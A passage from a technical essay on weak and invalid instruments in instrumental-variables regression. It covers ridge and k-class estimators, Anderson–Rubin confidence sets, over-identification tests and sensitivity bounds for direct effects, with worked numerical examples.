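The estimator is 2SLS when κ = 1 and OLS when κ = 0. For κ between 0 and 1, the OLS criterion acts as the penalty.

Andrews and Armstrong give the formula for one instrument and Fuller's constant set to 1. In the notation used here it is

estimate = (ab + γm)/(b² + γ)

where γ is the sampling variance of b, and m is the value that OLS converges to when the instrument is weak and the errors have constant variance. This is the penalised form with m as the target instead of zero, and with a penalty strength that comes from the data. Since b²/γ is the first-stage F-statistic, 2SLS gets a weight of F/(F + 1) and the target gets the rest.

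In the example, γ is again 0.01. If the confounder pulls OLS down to 0.5, Fuller's estimator gives 0.75, 0.71 and 0.03 in the three samples. In Hornung's first specification, where F is 3.67, Fuller's estimator puts a weight of 79% on 2SLS. Andrews and Armstrong report a 2SLS estimate of 3.48 and a Fuller estimate of 3.17, which implies that the shrinkage is towards about 2.0. The same amount of shrinkage towards zero would give 2.73.

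The drawback is that this target is confounded. In Andrews and Armstrong's simulations, Fuller's estimator was less dispersed than 2SLS at every setting and usually had a smaller median error. It did worse when the confounding was extreme (a correlation of 0.95) and the first stage was small.

Any estimator of β with finite MSE must be biased. Andrews and Armstrong prove that when the researcher knows the sign of π, exactly one non-random function of the reduced-form and first-stage estimates is unbiased for β, and its variance is infinite.

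*A statistician's guide* reports that a constant of 1 makes Fuller's estimator almost unbiased in large samples when the instruments are strong, and that a constant of 4 minimises the MSE among k-class estimators when they are weak. The second claim cannot hold for every degree of confounding, because OLS is also a k-class estimator and is hard to beat when there is little confounding and the instrument is very weak. Jakobsen and Peters (2020), in *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE*, instead choose κ from the data. Their estimator starts at OLS and moves towards 2SLS only until the Anderson–Rubin test no longer rejects the estimate. In their simulations it had a good MSE when the instruments were weak.

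### Choosing the penalty with held-out data

Rajkumar leaves open how to choose λ for a given dataset. Sengupta and Sowell (2019), in *The Ridge Path Estimator for Linear Instrumental Variables*, choose it by splitting the sample. They penalise the squared distance between the coefficients and a target that the researcher sets, because they argue that zero makes no sense for many economic quantities, such as risk aversion. They compute the estimate at every penalty strength on 70% of the observations, tracing a path from the 2SLS estimate to the target. They then pick the point on the path with the lowest 2SLS criterion in the remaining 30%.

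The 2SLS criterion uses only the part of the outcome that varies with the instruments, so in a large sample the true effect minimises it, whereas ordinary cross-validation favours a confounded slope.

Sengupta and Sowell simulated 10,000 datasets for each setting, with two causes, three instruments and true effects of zero. The instruments predicted the first cause well, and a parameter δ set how well they predicted the second. The table gives the combined MSE for both effects.

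| n | δ | Target for each effect | MSE, 2SLS | MSE, ridge path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 0.1 | 0.71 | 2.762 | 0.567 |
| 25 | 0.1 | 2.12 | 2.716 | 1.456 |
| 500 | 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.585 | 0.295 |
| 500 | 0.1 | 2.12 | 0.578 | 0.605 |
| 25 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.086 | 0.126 |
| 500 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.003 | 0.006 |

The penalty helped most in small samples with a weak first stage, even when the target was far from the truth. It raised the MSE when δ = 1. The 2SLS figures for δ = 0.1 need the same caution as Rajkumar's, because 2SLS has no finite variance with two causes and three instruments.

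The result in the first row depends heavily on its target. For the poorly measured effect alone, the ridge path estimator had an MSE of 0.531, while ignoring the data and reporting 0.71 would have given 0.5. The data did help with the distant target, where the estimator had an MSE of 1.401 and reporting 2.12 would have given 4.5.

With one instrument, a case these simulations do not cover, the method's formulas imply that the estimate is the median of three numbers: the target, the training sample's a/b and the test sample's a/b. The training path runs from the target to the training ratio. The test criterion is lowest at the test ratio, so the method picks the point on the path nearest to it. If the target is 0, the training ratio is 6 and the test ratio is 1, the estimate is 1. If the test ratio is −0.56 instead, the estimate is 0.

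One extreme ratio therefore cannot make the estimate extreme, but two on the same side can. The chance that both exceed a large value x falls roughly as 1/x², compared with 1/x for a single ratio, so the estimate has a finite mean but not a finite MSE. A weak instrument makes the held-out ratio as unreliable as the training ratio, so splitting the sample does not solve the problem of choosing λ.

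The median also explains why, as Sengupta and Sowell show theoretically, the chosen penalty is exactly zero about half the time in large samples. When both ratios are close to the truth and the target is further away, the test ratio is equally likely to fall on either side of the training ratio. If it falls on the side away from the target, the method applies no penalty.

The published version, *On the Asymptotic Distribution of Ridge Regression Estimators* (Sengupta and Sowell, 2020), splits the data at random and recomputes the final estimate on the full sample with the chosen penalty. Both versions assume that the instruments are formally strong, even if a given sample is imprecise. The 2019 version lists weak instruments as an open question.

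### Penalising the first stage

Since the weakness lies in the first stage, it seems natural to put the penalty there. With one instrument this does nothing useful. Ridge shrinks the first-stage slope from b to b/(1 + λ), so the fitted values of D are the old ones divided by 1 + λ. If the researcher uses these fitted values as the instrument for D, the factor appears in both covariances and cancels:

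[a/(1 + λ)] / [b/(1 + λ)] = a/b

If the researcher instead regresses Y directly on the shrunken fitted values, the estimate is (1 + λ)a/b. The penalty then inflates the estimate, because the same change in the outcome appears to come from a smaller change in the cause.

With many instruments a first-stage penalty can help, because it changes their relative weights. Recall that 2SLS with K instruments takes over a share of about 1/(1 + C/K) of the OLS bias. Farbmacher, Groh and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Many Instruments Problem using Random Matrix Theory*, show that ridge in the first stage changes this share to

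1/(1 + A × C/K)

where A equals 1 without a penalty and, under a mild condition on the instruments, initially rises as the penalty increases. They assume that each instrument has a small, independent, random effect on D.

Ridge helps by giving less weight to the eigenvectors of the instruments' covariance matrix along which the instruments vary little. When effects are small and random, most of the signal about D lies in the high-variation directions, but 2SLS picks up the same amount of chance correlation with the confounder in every direction. The low-variation directions therefore contribute mostly noise.

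Suppose half of the directions have an eigenvalue of 1.8 and half have 0.2. A penalty of 1 then keeps 60% of the signal and 40% of the noise, so A is about 1.47. With C/K = 2, the share of the OLS bias that remains falls from 33% to 25%. A stays at 1 if all the directions have the same eigenvalue, or if there is only one instrument and therefore only one direction.

A ridge penalty alone reduces the bias but does not remove it, so Farbmacher and colleagues also subtract the expected contribution of the noise. Without the penalty, the usual correction of this kind leaves only a fraction 1 − K/n of the signal, where K is the number of instruments and n the number of observations. That fraction is a quarter with 150 instruments and 200 observations, and zero when K = n. With the penalty, the correction removes less of the signal and works even when there are more instruments than observations.

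The corrected estimator converges to the true effect at every penalty strength, so Farbmacher and colleagues choose the penalty that minimises the estimated variance, without trading variance against bias. In their simulations, the estimator could be more precise than limited-information maximum likelihood, a standard alternative to 2SLS with many instruments. Ridge also appears in tests designed for many weak instruments, although *Inference of high-dimensional weak instrumental variable regression models without ridge-regularization* (2025) objects that these tests often require a separate optimisation to set the penalty.

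These results are compatible with the theorem that no estimator is consistent under weak identification. Farbmacher and colleagues let C grow in proportion to the sample size, so that many instruments that are each weak are jointly informative. With a single instrument and a C of 1, there is no such joint information for a penalty to use.

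## Confidence intervals when identification is weak

A penalty can lower the MSE of an estimate without showing how far the estimate might be from the truth. In the earlier case with a true effect of 1, a C of 1 and 10,000 observations, Rajkumar's estimates centre on about 0.09 with a standard deviation of 0.12. An interval of two standard deviations either side of the estimate is about half a unit wide and misses the true effect in practically every sample.

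A 95% confidence set is a rule that assigns a set of values to each sample. The set must contain the true value in at least 95% of samples, whatever the truth is. That last condition is the hardest to meet when π may be close to zero.

### Why a valid set must sometimes be infinite

When π is exactly zero, β is not identified, and a valid 95% confidence set for β must be unbounded in at least 95% of samples. To see why, suppose β is a million and π is tiny but not zero. A valid set must then contain a million in at least 95% of samples. Data generated with a tiny π look almost exactly like data generated with π = 0, so the set must also contain a million at least 95% of the time when π = 0. The same argument applies to any other number, however large, so no finite bound can contain the set in more than 5% of samples.

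Gleser and Hwang (1987), in *The Nonexistence of 100(1-α)% Confidence Sets of Finite Expected Diameter*, proved that in regressions with mismeasured regressors and related problems, no interval has both a positive confidence level and a finite expected length. Dufour (1997), in *Some Impossibility Theorems in Econometrics with Applications to Structural and Dynamic Models*, extended this result to instrumental variables. He also showed that a valid confidence set must have some chance of being unbounded even when the instrument is strong, because with normal errors any sample that can occur at π = 0 can also occur, however rarely, at any other π.

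An interval that is finite in every sample, such as the usual 2SLS interval, therefore has a confidence level of zero. Dufour notes that bootstrapping does not help if it also produces finite intervals. Zero is the worst-case coverage over all combinations of β and π, not the coverage in a typical application. For any fixed nonzero π, the coverage of the 2SLS interval approaches 95% as n grows, but at any given n, some values of π are small enough that coverage falls far below 95%. Hwang and Liu (1992), in *Existence and nonexistence theorems of finite diameter sequential confidence regions*, make the same distinction for regressions with mismeasured regressors.

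The result also applies to ridge. The estimate ab/(b² + γ) is finite in every sample, so adding and subtracting a multiple of a finite standard error always gives a finite interval. Such an interval therefore has no guaranteed coverage, however the standard error is calculated.

Setting a limit on β in advance can fix this. If β must lie between −B and B, a valid 95% interval can always be finite, but Dufour shows that at π = 0 it must still span the whole range in at least 90% of samples. The interval must contain each of −B and B in at least 95% of samples, so it must contain both in at least 90%. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) derives the same figure for an unknown proportion between 0 and 1 when the data carry no information about it.

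Tsao (1998) showed that if a researcher uses a valid method but reports its interval only when it is finite, then under some conditions the minimum coverage among the reported intervals is again zero.

### Building the Anderson–Rubin set

The Anderson–Rubin (AR) test gives a confidence set with the right coverage at any π, provided the instrument is exogenous. With one instrument, computing the set takes only school algebra.

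Pick a candidate effect β₀ and subtract β₀D from Y. If β₀ is the true effect, what remains is ε, which has zero covariance with Z in the population. The sample covariance of Z with Y − β₀D is a − β₀b, so for the true effect this should differ from zero only by sampling noise. Write s_a² and s_b² for the sampling variances of a and b, and s_ab for their covariance. Keep β₀ if

(a − β₀b)² ≤ 3.84 × (s_a² − 2β₀s_ab + β₀²s_b²)

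where 3.84 is 1.96 squared. The confidence set contains every β₀ that passes. Because the test never divides by b, the true β passes in 95% of samples even if the instrument is useless. Collecting terms gives a quadratic:

(b² − 3.84s_b²)β₀² − 2(ab − 3.84s_ab)β₀ + (a² − 3.84s_a²) ≤ 0

When the first-stage F, b²/s_b², exceeds 3.84, the coefficient on β₀² is positive and the confidence set is a finite interval. When F is below 3.84, the coefficient is negative and the set is either the whole line or the whole line with a gap in it.

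The table uses the earlier example with 100 observations and β = 1. With ε and η independent, s_a² is 0.02, and s_b² and s_ab are both 0.01.

| a | b | F | Conventional 95% interval | AR 95% set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 25 | 0.61 to 1.39 | 0.57 to 1.43 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 6.25 | 0.22 to 1.78 | −0.26 to 2.26 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.02 to 1.98 | −3.92 to 5.92 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | −0.96 to 2.96 | the whole line |
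| 0.40 | 0.10 | 1 | −2.20 to 10.20 | below −1.77 or above 1.66 |

The 2SLS estimate is 1 in every row but the last, where it is 4. With a strong instrument, the two methods give nearly the same interval. At an F of 6.25, the conventional interval excludes zero but the AR set includes it. For β₀ = 0, the AR test is only a test of whether Z predicts Y, and in this row a is 1.8 standard errors from zero. In the last row Z clearly predicts Y, but we can't tell from the sample whether Z raises or lowers D. So the effect is not zero, and it could be large in either direction.

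In this setting the AR set is unbounded whenever F falls below 3.84. That happens in 95% of samples at C = 0, 83% at C = 1, 11% at C = 10 and about 0.1% at C = 25. The 95% rate at C = 0 is the minimum possible under Dufour's theorem.

With one instrument, the set is never empty, because the 2SLS estimate always passes the test. According to 2020 lecture slides from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), no unbiased test is more powerful in this case, and the AR test loses no power relative to the t-test when the instrument is strong.

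With several instruments, the AR set can be empty, which Dufour interprets as a rejection of the model. *Confidence Sets under Weak Identification* (Moreira and Schlemper, 2026) gives an example using US data on how far households shift consumption over time when interest rates change. The conventional interval ran from −0.09 to 0.20, the AR set was empty, and a related test that is also valid with weak instruments gave an unbounded interval.

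Software can misreport these outcomes. Many researchers find the set by testing a grid of candidate values around the 2SLS estimate. Across 158 published specifications, Moreira and Schlemper found that a standard Stata command misclassified the set as bounded or unbounded more than 40% of the time. With one instrument, researchers can avoid this error by solving the quadratic instead.

### Unbiased estimates and the sign of the first stage

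Hirano and Porter (2015), in *Location Properties of Point Estimators in Linear Instrumental Variables and Related Models*, prove that when π is unrestricted, no estimator of β is unbiased and none has its median at β for all parameter values. If an interval around a ridge estimate fails because the estimate is biased, switching to an unbiased estimator is therefore not an option.

If the effect of Z on Y is fixed at 1, then β = 1/π. As π falls towards zero from above, β grows without limit, but when π is just below zero, β is large and negative. With normal errors, if an estimator has a mean, that mean changes smoothly with π, so it cannot equal β for every nonzero π.

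The argument needs values of π on both sides of zero, so it fails if the researcher knows the sign. Hirano and Porter credit Andrews and Armstrong with this point in their *Note on "Location Properties of Point Estimators in Linear Instrumental Variables and Related Models"*. For π > 0, Andrews and Armstrong replace 1/b with

τ = [1 − Φ(t)] / [s_b φ(t)], where t = b/s_b

and Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density. This quantity is always positive, is close to 1/b when t is large, and has a mean of exactly 1/π. Their estimator is

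m + τ(a − mb)

where m = s_ab/s_b² is the weak-instrument OLS limit that also served as Fuller's target. Subtracting mb makes a − mb independent of b, and therefore of τ. The mean of the product is then (1/π)(πβ − mπ) = β − m, and adding m gives β.

Angrist and Kolesár doubt that this is useful in practice, because a researcher who knows the sign of π is unlikely to report an estimate from a sample where b has the wrong sign. By their formulas, at C = 1 the estimator's mean bias is 36% of the OLS bias in samples with the right sign and −191% in the others, and these biases cancel only when averaged over all samples. They prefer to use ordinary 2SLS only when b has the expected sign. This restriction roughly halves the median bias of 2SLS and barely changes the coverage of its intervals.

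Andrews and Armstrong also caution that finding the best estimator and finding the best confidence set are separate problems. An unbiased estimate does not come with a valid finite interval, and Dufour's theorem still applies when the sign of π is known, since π can be arbitrarily close to zero from above.

### A ridge penalty inside the test

Ridge can be part of a valid procedure if it does not shrink β. *A Ridge-Regularised Jackknifed Anderson-Rubin Test* (Dovì, Kock and Mavroeidis, 2022) uses it to handle many instruments, possibly more than there are observations.

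As in the AR test, they pick a β₀ and compute each observation's residual, eᵢ = Yᵢ − β₀Dᵢ. If β₀ is right, observations with similar instrument values should have no tendency towards similar residuals. The test statistic adds up Pᵢⱼeᵢeⱼ over all pairs of different observations and divides by an estimate of its standard deviation. The weights Pᵢⱼ come from the matrix

P = Z(Z′Z + γI)⁻¹Z′

and measure how alike the instruments of observations i and j are. Leaving out the pairs with i = j (the "jackknife") removes the terms eᵢ², whose average is positive even when β₀ is right. It also lets the test tolerate errors with unequal variances. The ridge term γ makes the inverse exist when there are more instruments than observations.

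If β₀ is the true value of β, the statistic approaches a standard normal distribution as the sample grows, so a 5% test rejects β₀ when the statistic exceeds 1.645. The proof assumes independent errors and some conditions on the instruments, but nothing about the first stage, so the error rate holds in large samples even if every instrument is irrelevant. Dovì and colleagues choose γ to maximize the sum of the squared weights over those pairs. That choice depends only on the instruments and requires no guess about the size of β.

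The simulations used 100 observations. With 30 instruments, the rule gave γ = 0, and a jackknife test without ridge had slightly more power than the ridge test. With 90 instruments, the rule gave γ = 12. The ridge test kept its nominal 5% error rate, while the test without ridge rejected a true hypothesis 18.9% of the time. With 190 instruments, the test without ridge could not be computed.

Dovì and colleagues revisited a study of how easily immigrant and native workers substitute for each other in 124 US cities. Interacting 38 countries of origin with the control variables gave 342 instruments. The ridge test still produced usable confidence sets, which led to the same qualitative conclusions as the original 38 instruments. An earlier ridge-based AR test, whose theory requires errors of equal variance, gave empty sets.

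### The dispute over one instrument

Economists disagree about whether the AR set should replace the conventional interval when there is a single instrument. Angrist and Kolesár's defence of the conventional interval relies on ρ, the degree of endogeneity, being moderate. A nominal 5% test rejects a true hypothesis no more than 5% of the time if ρ is below 0.565 in absolute value, whatever the strength of the instrument. They argue that plausible effect sizes keep ρ low, using the approximation

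ρ ≈ (standard deviation of D / standard deviation of Y) × (OLS slope − β)

In the quarter-of-birth data, ρ is at most about 0.41 in absolute value if the true return to schooling lies between zero and twice the OLS estimate. Coverage would become a concern only if the return were at least three times the OLS estimate.

This is compatible with Dufour's theorem because the zero coverage occurs where ρ approaches 1 or −1, which happens when β moves far from the OLS slope. Limiting ρ therefore limits β, and that is why Angrist and Kolesár's finite intervals can be trustworthy without contradicting the theorem. Applied papers that report such intervals rarely state the limit.

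Keane and Neal would use the AR test even with strong instruments, because they found that standard errors tend to be small when estimates are close to OLS, which distorts t-tests until F is in the thousands. In the 2024 version of their guide, they report that the AR test often reverses the t-test's result in papers published in the *American Economic Review* between 2011 and 2023.

Angrist and Kolesár reply that the usual standard for an interval is how often it covers the truth across all samples, not across samples with a particular estimate. That is a fair account of what a confidence level means, but it is little help to people who read mostly significant results.

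Angrist and Kolesár calculate that the AR set is 15% to 32% longer than the conventional interval at F = 16, and 9% to 18% longer at F = 25. An alternative called tF, which widens the conventional interval according to F and assumes the worst possible ρ, makes it 42% longer at F = 16 and 25% longer at F = 25. *An Empirical Comparison of Weak-IV-Robust Procedures in Just-Identified Models* (2025) also finds that AR intervals are typically shorter than tF intervals in data from the *American Economic Review*. With a strong instrument, then, the AR set protects against weak identification with little loss of precision. When F is below 3.84, the AR set is infinite, and a researcher who wants a finite answer has to defend a limit on β.

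### Buying a finite interval with a stated bound

Armstrong, Kolesár and Kwon (2020), in *Bias-Aware Inference in Regularized Regression Models*, make such a limit explicit, though for ordinary regression with many control variables rather than instrumental-variables regression. The researcher states a bound on how large the control coefficients can be. The estimator balances the worst bias possible under that bound against variance, and the confidence interval allows for the bias that remains.

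In the earlier one-number example, the unbiased estimate x has a variance of 4, so its 95% interval is x ± 3.92. Halving x cuts the standard deviation from 2 to 1. If θ is at most 3 in absolute value, the bias is at most 1.5, and the bias-aware interval is 0.5x ± 3.15. The 3.15 is the largest bias, 1.5, plus 1.645 standard deviations, because at that bias nearly all the misses fall on one side. This interval is 20% shorter than the original and still covers the truth at least 95% of the time. Ignoring the bias and reporting 0.5x ± 1.96 would cover a θ of 3 only 68% of the time.

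The bias-aware interval's coverage is guaranteed only if θ lies within the assumed bound. If θ is 6, the interval covers it 56% of the time. A cautious bound of 10 would widen the interval to ±6.65, and the researcher would then do better to shrink less.

For an instrumental-variable estimate, the simplest way to use a bound B is to cut the AR set off at −B and B. With B = 2, the set in the second row of the AR table becomes −0.26 to 2, so the data still rule out values between −2 and −0.26. The set in the fourth row becomes −2 to 2, so the data don't narrow the assumed range.

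The bound B also has to come from outside the sample. If a researcher estimates B from the same data and allows any finite value, the interval is finite in every sample even though β has no prior limit, so its guaranteed coverage is again zero.

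## When the instrument is invalid

Every interval in the previous section needs an exogenous instrument, and that includes the Anderson–Rubin set. Suppose instead that Z has its own effect on the outcome, of size δ:

Y = βD + δZ + ε

The first stage is unchanged, and Z still has variance 1 and no relation to ε or η. Its covariance with Y is now βπ + δ, and its covariance with D is still π, so in a large sample 2SLS settles at

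β + δ/π

The weaker the instrument, the more it magnifies a given violation. A δ of 0.05 moves the estimate by 0.1 if π is 0.5, by 0.5 if π is 0.1, and by 2.5 if π is 0.02. In the earlier training-course example, a €50 direct effect turned a true effect of €1,000 into an estimate of €1,500. If the letter had raised attendance by one percentage point instead of ten, the estimate would have been €6,000.

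### Right by luck

Rajkumar adds λ to the denominator and assumes exogeneity throughout. With a fixed λ and an invalid instrument, that estimator settles at

(βπ + δ)/(π + λ)

which equals β only if λ = δ/β. The table takes β = 1, π = 0.1 and λ = 0.05.

| True δ | 2SLS | Ridge | λ that would give the true effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.33 | −0.05 |

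When δ is 0.05, ridge gives exactly the true effect, but only because λ happens to equal δ/β. When δ is −0.05, the direct effect has already pulled 2SLS halfway to zero, and ridge pulls it further. Correcting this would require subtracting 0.05 from the denominator, which is the opposite of shrinkage. Penalising the coefficient instead, with γ = 0.005, gives the same values in the ridge column, so the better-behaved form of the estimator has the same problem.

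An analyst can't tell from the data which case applies. For any other value β′, we can rewrite the outcome equation as

Y = β′D + [δ + (β − β′)π]Z + [ε + (β − β′)η]

and the new error term is still unrelated to Z. So a 2SLS limit of 1.5 fits an effect of 1 with δ = 0.05 exactly as well as an effect of 2 with δ = −0.05. Ridge reports 1 either way. This is non-identification, and a larger sample only measures the two covariances more accurately without splitting the first into βπ and δ.

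Cross-validation fails for the same reason, since the held-out data also contain the direct effect. Sengupta and Sowell's held-out criterion is lowest at the ratio of the two covariances, here 1.5, so their estimate approaches that value in a large sample.

More data can make a confidence set less likely to contain the true effect. At the true effect, the quantity that the Anderson–Rubin test compares with zero now centres on δ. With δ = 0.05 and independent ε and η, each with variance 1, the 95% set contains the true effect in 92% of samples of 100 observations, 29% of samples of 2,500 and 0.1% of samples of 10,000.

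### Quarter of birth again

In *Problems with Instrumental Variables Estimation*, Bound, Jaeger and Baker (1995) questioned both the strength and the validity of quarter of birth as an instrument. They accepted that compulsory-schooling laws make schooling depend on quarter of birth, but doubted that schooling is the only route from quarter of birth to earnings. They cited research linking season of birth to school performance, schizophrenia and family income.

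Such links can be very weak and still matter. With one instrument, and u standing for everything in Y other than βD, their formula is

error of 2SLS / error of OLS = [corr(Z,u) / corr(D,u)] / corr(D,Z)

where the errors are those that remain in an infinitely large sample. Quarter of birth explained between 0.01% and 0.02% of the variation in schooling. An R² of 0.01% is a correlation of 0.01, so 2SLS does worse than OLS as soon as the instrument's correlation with u exceeds a hundredth of schooling's.

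Bound and colleagues then estimated how much family income alone could contribute. In the 1980 US census, the families of children up to age three born in the first quarter had about 2.4% less income per head than the families of other children. Earlier studies had found a correlation of at least 0.4 between parents' and children's incomes. Multiplying the two figures, they predicted that men born in the first quarter would earn about 0.95% less than other men. The actual gap was 1.1%.

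If we take that figure at face value, schooling explains a gap of only 0.15%. Dividing by the 0.106-year difference in schooling between the groups gives a return of about 1.4% a year instead of 10%. Family income also affects how long children stay in school, by about 0.03 years here, and allowing for that raises the return to about 2%. The calculation is rough because it uses children in 1980 to stand in for men born in the 1930s. Bound and colleagues think this understates the gap in family income, since births have become less seasonal.

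They also found that, in Angrist and Krueger's own results, adding controls for race, marital status, urban residence and region reduced one OLS estimate by 11%, from 0.071 to 0.063, but the matching 2SLS estimate by 21%, from 0.076 to 0.060. Quarter of birth must therefore be related to those controls, which makes it harder to believe that it is unrelated to unmeasured factors. Bound and Jaeger (1996) later argued that the association between quarter of birth and earnings is too strong for school laws alone to explain.

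### What over-identification tests can detect

A single instrument gives only one estimate, so there is no second estimate to compare it with. Two instruments give two estimates, which in a large sample converge to β + δ₁/π₁ and β + δ₂/π₂. An over-identification test, such as the Sargan test or Hansen's J-test, checks whether the estimates differ by more than sampling noise would explain. It can detect a difference between δ₁/π₁ and δ₂/π₂, but it cannot detect a bias that is the same in both estimates.

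Suppose the employment office follows its letter with a reminder to a random half of the unemployed, and the reminder also mentions the tax credit. The letter raises attendance by ten percentage points and adds €50 to income directly, while the reminder raises attendance by five points and adds €25. Both instruments give an estimate of €1,500, so the test finds no conflict at any sample size. *Sensitivity Analysis for Instrumental Variables Regression With Overidentifying Restrictions* (Small, 2007) notes that the test has no power against certain violations and can have low power against many others. *A cautionary note on tests of overidentifying restrictions* (Parente and Santos Silva, 2012) argues that such tests give little information about validity.

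Bound and colleagues ran the test on five quarter-of-birth specifications and got statistics between 0.73 and 0.93, where valid instruments would give about 1. These results are no evidence against the instruments, but all of the instruments were built from quarter of birth, so they could all be invalid if children born in winter tend to come from poorer families.

The over-identification test is even less useful when instruments are weak. Suppose two unrelated instruments each have π = 0.1, and only one has a direct effect of 0.05 on the outcome. If the true effect is 1, 2SLS converges to 1.25. With 1,000 observations and the same errors as before, the expected first-stage F is about 11, so the instruments would typically pass the rule of ten. Yet a 5% over-identification test rejects in only about 19% of samples. Simulations in *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) also show that a 1% Sargan test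 has very low power when even one of two instruments is weak.

*Overidentification testing with weak instruments and heteroskedasticity* (Lane and Windmeijer, 2025) shows that the J-test can also reject valid instruments far too often when instruments are weak and the errors have unequal variances. Lane and Windmeijer re-examined how far households shift consumption when interest rates change, a problem where many studies had rejected their instruments. An alternative, the Kleibergen–Paap test, rejected at about its nominal 5% rate, and they attribute many of the earlier rejections to the J-test itself.

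Even a correct rejection does not always mean an instrument is invalid. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) points out that different instruments change the behaviour of different people. If the letter mainly persuades school leavers to take the course and the reminder mainly persuades older workers, the two estimates can differ because the course benefits one group more.

### Stating how large the direct effect could be

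The data don't provide an estimate of δ, so the researcher has to assume something about it. If δ were known, the researcher could correct the estimate by subtracting δ from cov(Y,Z) before dividing by cov(D,Z). *Plausibly Exogenous* (Conley, Hansen and Rossi, 2012) builds on this correction by letting the researcher state a range or a prior distribution for δ instead of making the usual assumption that it is exactly zero.

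In the case where the covariances settle at 0.15 and 0.1, if the researcher is confident that δ lies between −0.05 and 0.05, the effect must lie between 1 and 2, before allowing for sampling error. With π = 0.5 and the same true values, the range would be 1 to 1.2. If the researcher knows only that δ is not negative, the effect in the first case is still at most 1.5.

If the prior for δ is normal with mean zero and standard deviation ω, uncertainty about δ adds ω²/π² to the variance. When ω is 0.025, the 95% interval is 1.5 ± 0.54 at 10,000 observations and 1.5 ± 0.49 at a million. More observations will not narrow it further, because the remaining width comes from the researcher's uncertainty about δ.

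The range for δ needs a basis, such as Bound and colleagues' family-income calculation. Another possible basis is data on people whom the instrument cannot affect through D. If some of the unemployed live too far away to attend the course, any income gap among them between those who got the letter and those who didn't must come from the tax credit. That gap also estimates δ for everyone else, provided the credit is worth as much to them.

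Conley and colleagues applied their methods to retirement saving, the demand for margarine and the returns to schooling, and found that the results stayed informative in two of the three. Clarke and Matta provide Stata commands for these methods and for Nevo and Rosen's bounds, which also allow an invalid instrument. *OpenCollab* (2026), a paper on teams of AI coding agents, derives a similar bound for experiments with imperfect adherence. Under this bound, the possible error grows as adherence falls.

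Researchers can also ask how large the direct effect δ would have to be to overturn a result. For three published studies with yes-or-no outcomes, *Plausibly Exogenous Instruments in Probit Models* (2026) reports the smallest δ at which the 95% interval includes zero and the smallest at which the estimate changes sign. In the linear one-instrument case, the sign changes when δ equals the whole estimated effect of Z on Y, however strong the instrument is. For quarter of birth, that effect is a 1.1% wage gap, and Bound and colleagues had a plausible explanation for a gap of 0.95%.

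These calculations assume that D has the same effect on everyone. *Assessing Sensitivity to IV Exclusion and Exogeneity without First Stage Monotonicity* (2026) drops that assumption and lets the user move gradually from full exogeneity to no assumption about the instrument, with bounds that widen along the way. *Sensitivity Analysis for Instrumental Variables Under Joint Relaxations of Monotonicity and Independence* (2026) relaxes both exogeneity and monotonicity, the assumption that the instrument never pushes anyone's treatment the opposite way, and finds the weakest assumptions under which a conclusion still holds. When this method was applied to a 1998 study by Angrist and Evans, conclusions about family size and unemployment were highly sensitive to violations of these assumptions.

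### Estimators between OLS and 2SLS

If 2SLS is suspect because of the instrument and OLS because of confounding, a compromise between them looks attractive. Fuller's estimator and other k-class estimators are compromises of this kind, and so is a more recent method, anchor regression, which minimises

OLS criterion + (w − 1) × 2SLS criterion

*Anchor regression* (2018) shows that w = 1 gives OLS and that the estimate approaches 2SLS as w goes to infinity. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) notes that this is another form of the k-class, which statisticians first proposed mainly to reduce the variance of 2SLS.

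Whether a compromise between OLS and 2SLS helps again depends on δ. With β = 1 and π = 0.1 as before, let a confounder give ε and η a covariance of 0.5. If δ is 0.05, OLS, 2SLS and anchor regression at every w all converge to 1.5, so OLS and 2SLS agree on a wrong answer despite their different weaknesses. If δ is −0.05, OLS converges to 1.49 and 2SLS to 0.5. The true value lies between them, and anchor regression with w = 100 recovers it exactly, but nobody could find that w without knowing δ and the confounding.

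Anchor regression is designed for prediction. With one instrument, it gives the slope that OLS would give if the variance of Z were w times as large. That slope is useful for predicting Y from D in places or years where Z varies more than in the training data. *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE* proves that k-class estimators are optimal for this kind of prediction when interventions have a bounded size. The direct effect δ doesn't harm such a prediction, because it will also be present in the new data, but it does bias an estimate of what changing D would do to Y. *Causality and Generalizability* (2021) says that inferring a causal parameter is not the motivation for anchor regression.

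### A prior on the wrong quantity

A ridge penalty is a prior on β, so ridge IV still lacks the prior on δ that Conley and colleagues ask for.

Suppose β has a normal prior centred on zero with variance τ², and δ is exactly zero, as ridge IV assumes. As the sample grows, the matching penalty shrinks, the prior's influence disappears, and the estimate converges to 1.5. If the assumption about δ is dropped and not replaced, the data constrain only the sum βπ + δ. Any β then fits with a suitable δ, so even a million observations leave the researcher's beliefs about β unchanged.

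There is one reading under which a penalty that stays fixed as the sample grows makes sense. Let δ have its own normal prior, independent of β and centred on zero, with variance ω². In a very large sample the updated average for β is

(βπ + δ)π / (π² + ω²/τ²)

where β and δ are the true values. This is the limit of the penalised-coefficient form of ridge, with γ = ω²/τ². So a fixed penalty does amount to a belief about δ, but only in combination with a belief about β, and γ gives just the ratio of the two variances. With τ = 1, the γ of 0.005 used above implies direct effects with a standard deviation of about 0.07.

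The same prior also determines how uncertain the answer should be. When ridge was exactly right, the 95% interval runs from −0.13 to 2.13, and more data would not narrow it. When ridge gave 0.33, the interval runs from −0.80 to 1.46. Both intervals contain the true effect of 1, but they also contain zero, so we can't tell from either whether the effect is positive.

A tight enough prior on β would solve the problem, but a researcher who knew β that well would not need the instrument. A looser belief about β can still help when it comes with a belief about the confounding. *A Framework for Eliciting, Incorporating, and Disciplining Identification Beliefs in Linear Models* (DiTraglia and García-Jimeno, 2020) stresses that beliefs about instrument validity are not independent of a researcher's other beliefs. In the simplest specification that Bound and colleagues report, OLS gives a return to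 schooling of 0.063 and 2SLS gives 0.142, with a standard error of 0.033. Anyone who thinks ability inflates the OLS estimate must think the true return is below 0.063. They then have to explain the 2SLS estimate by chance, by unusually high returns among the men the school laws affected, or by a direct effect of quarter of birth on earnings.

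## Which AI measurements resemble a weak-instrument problem

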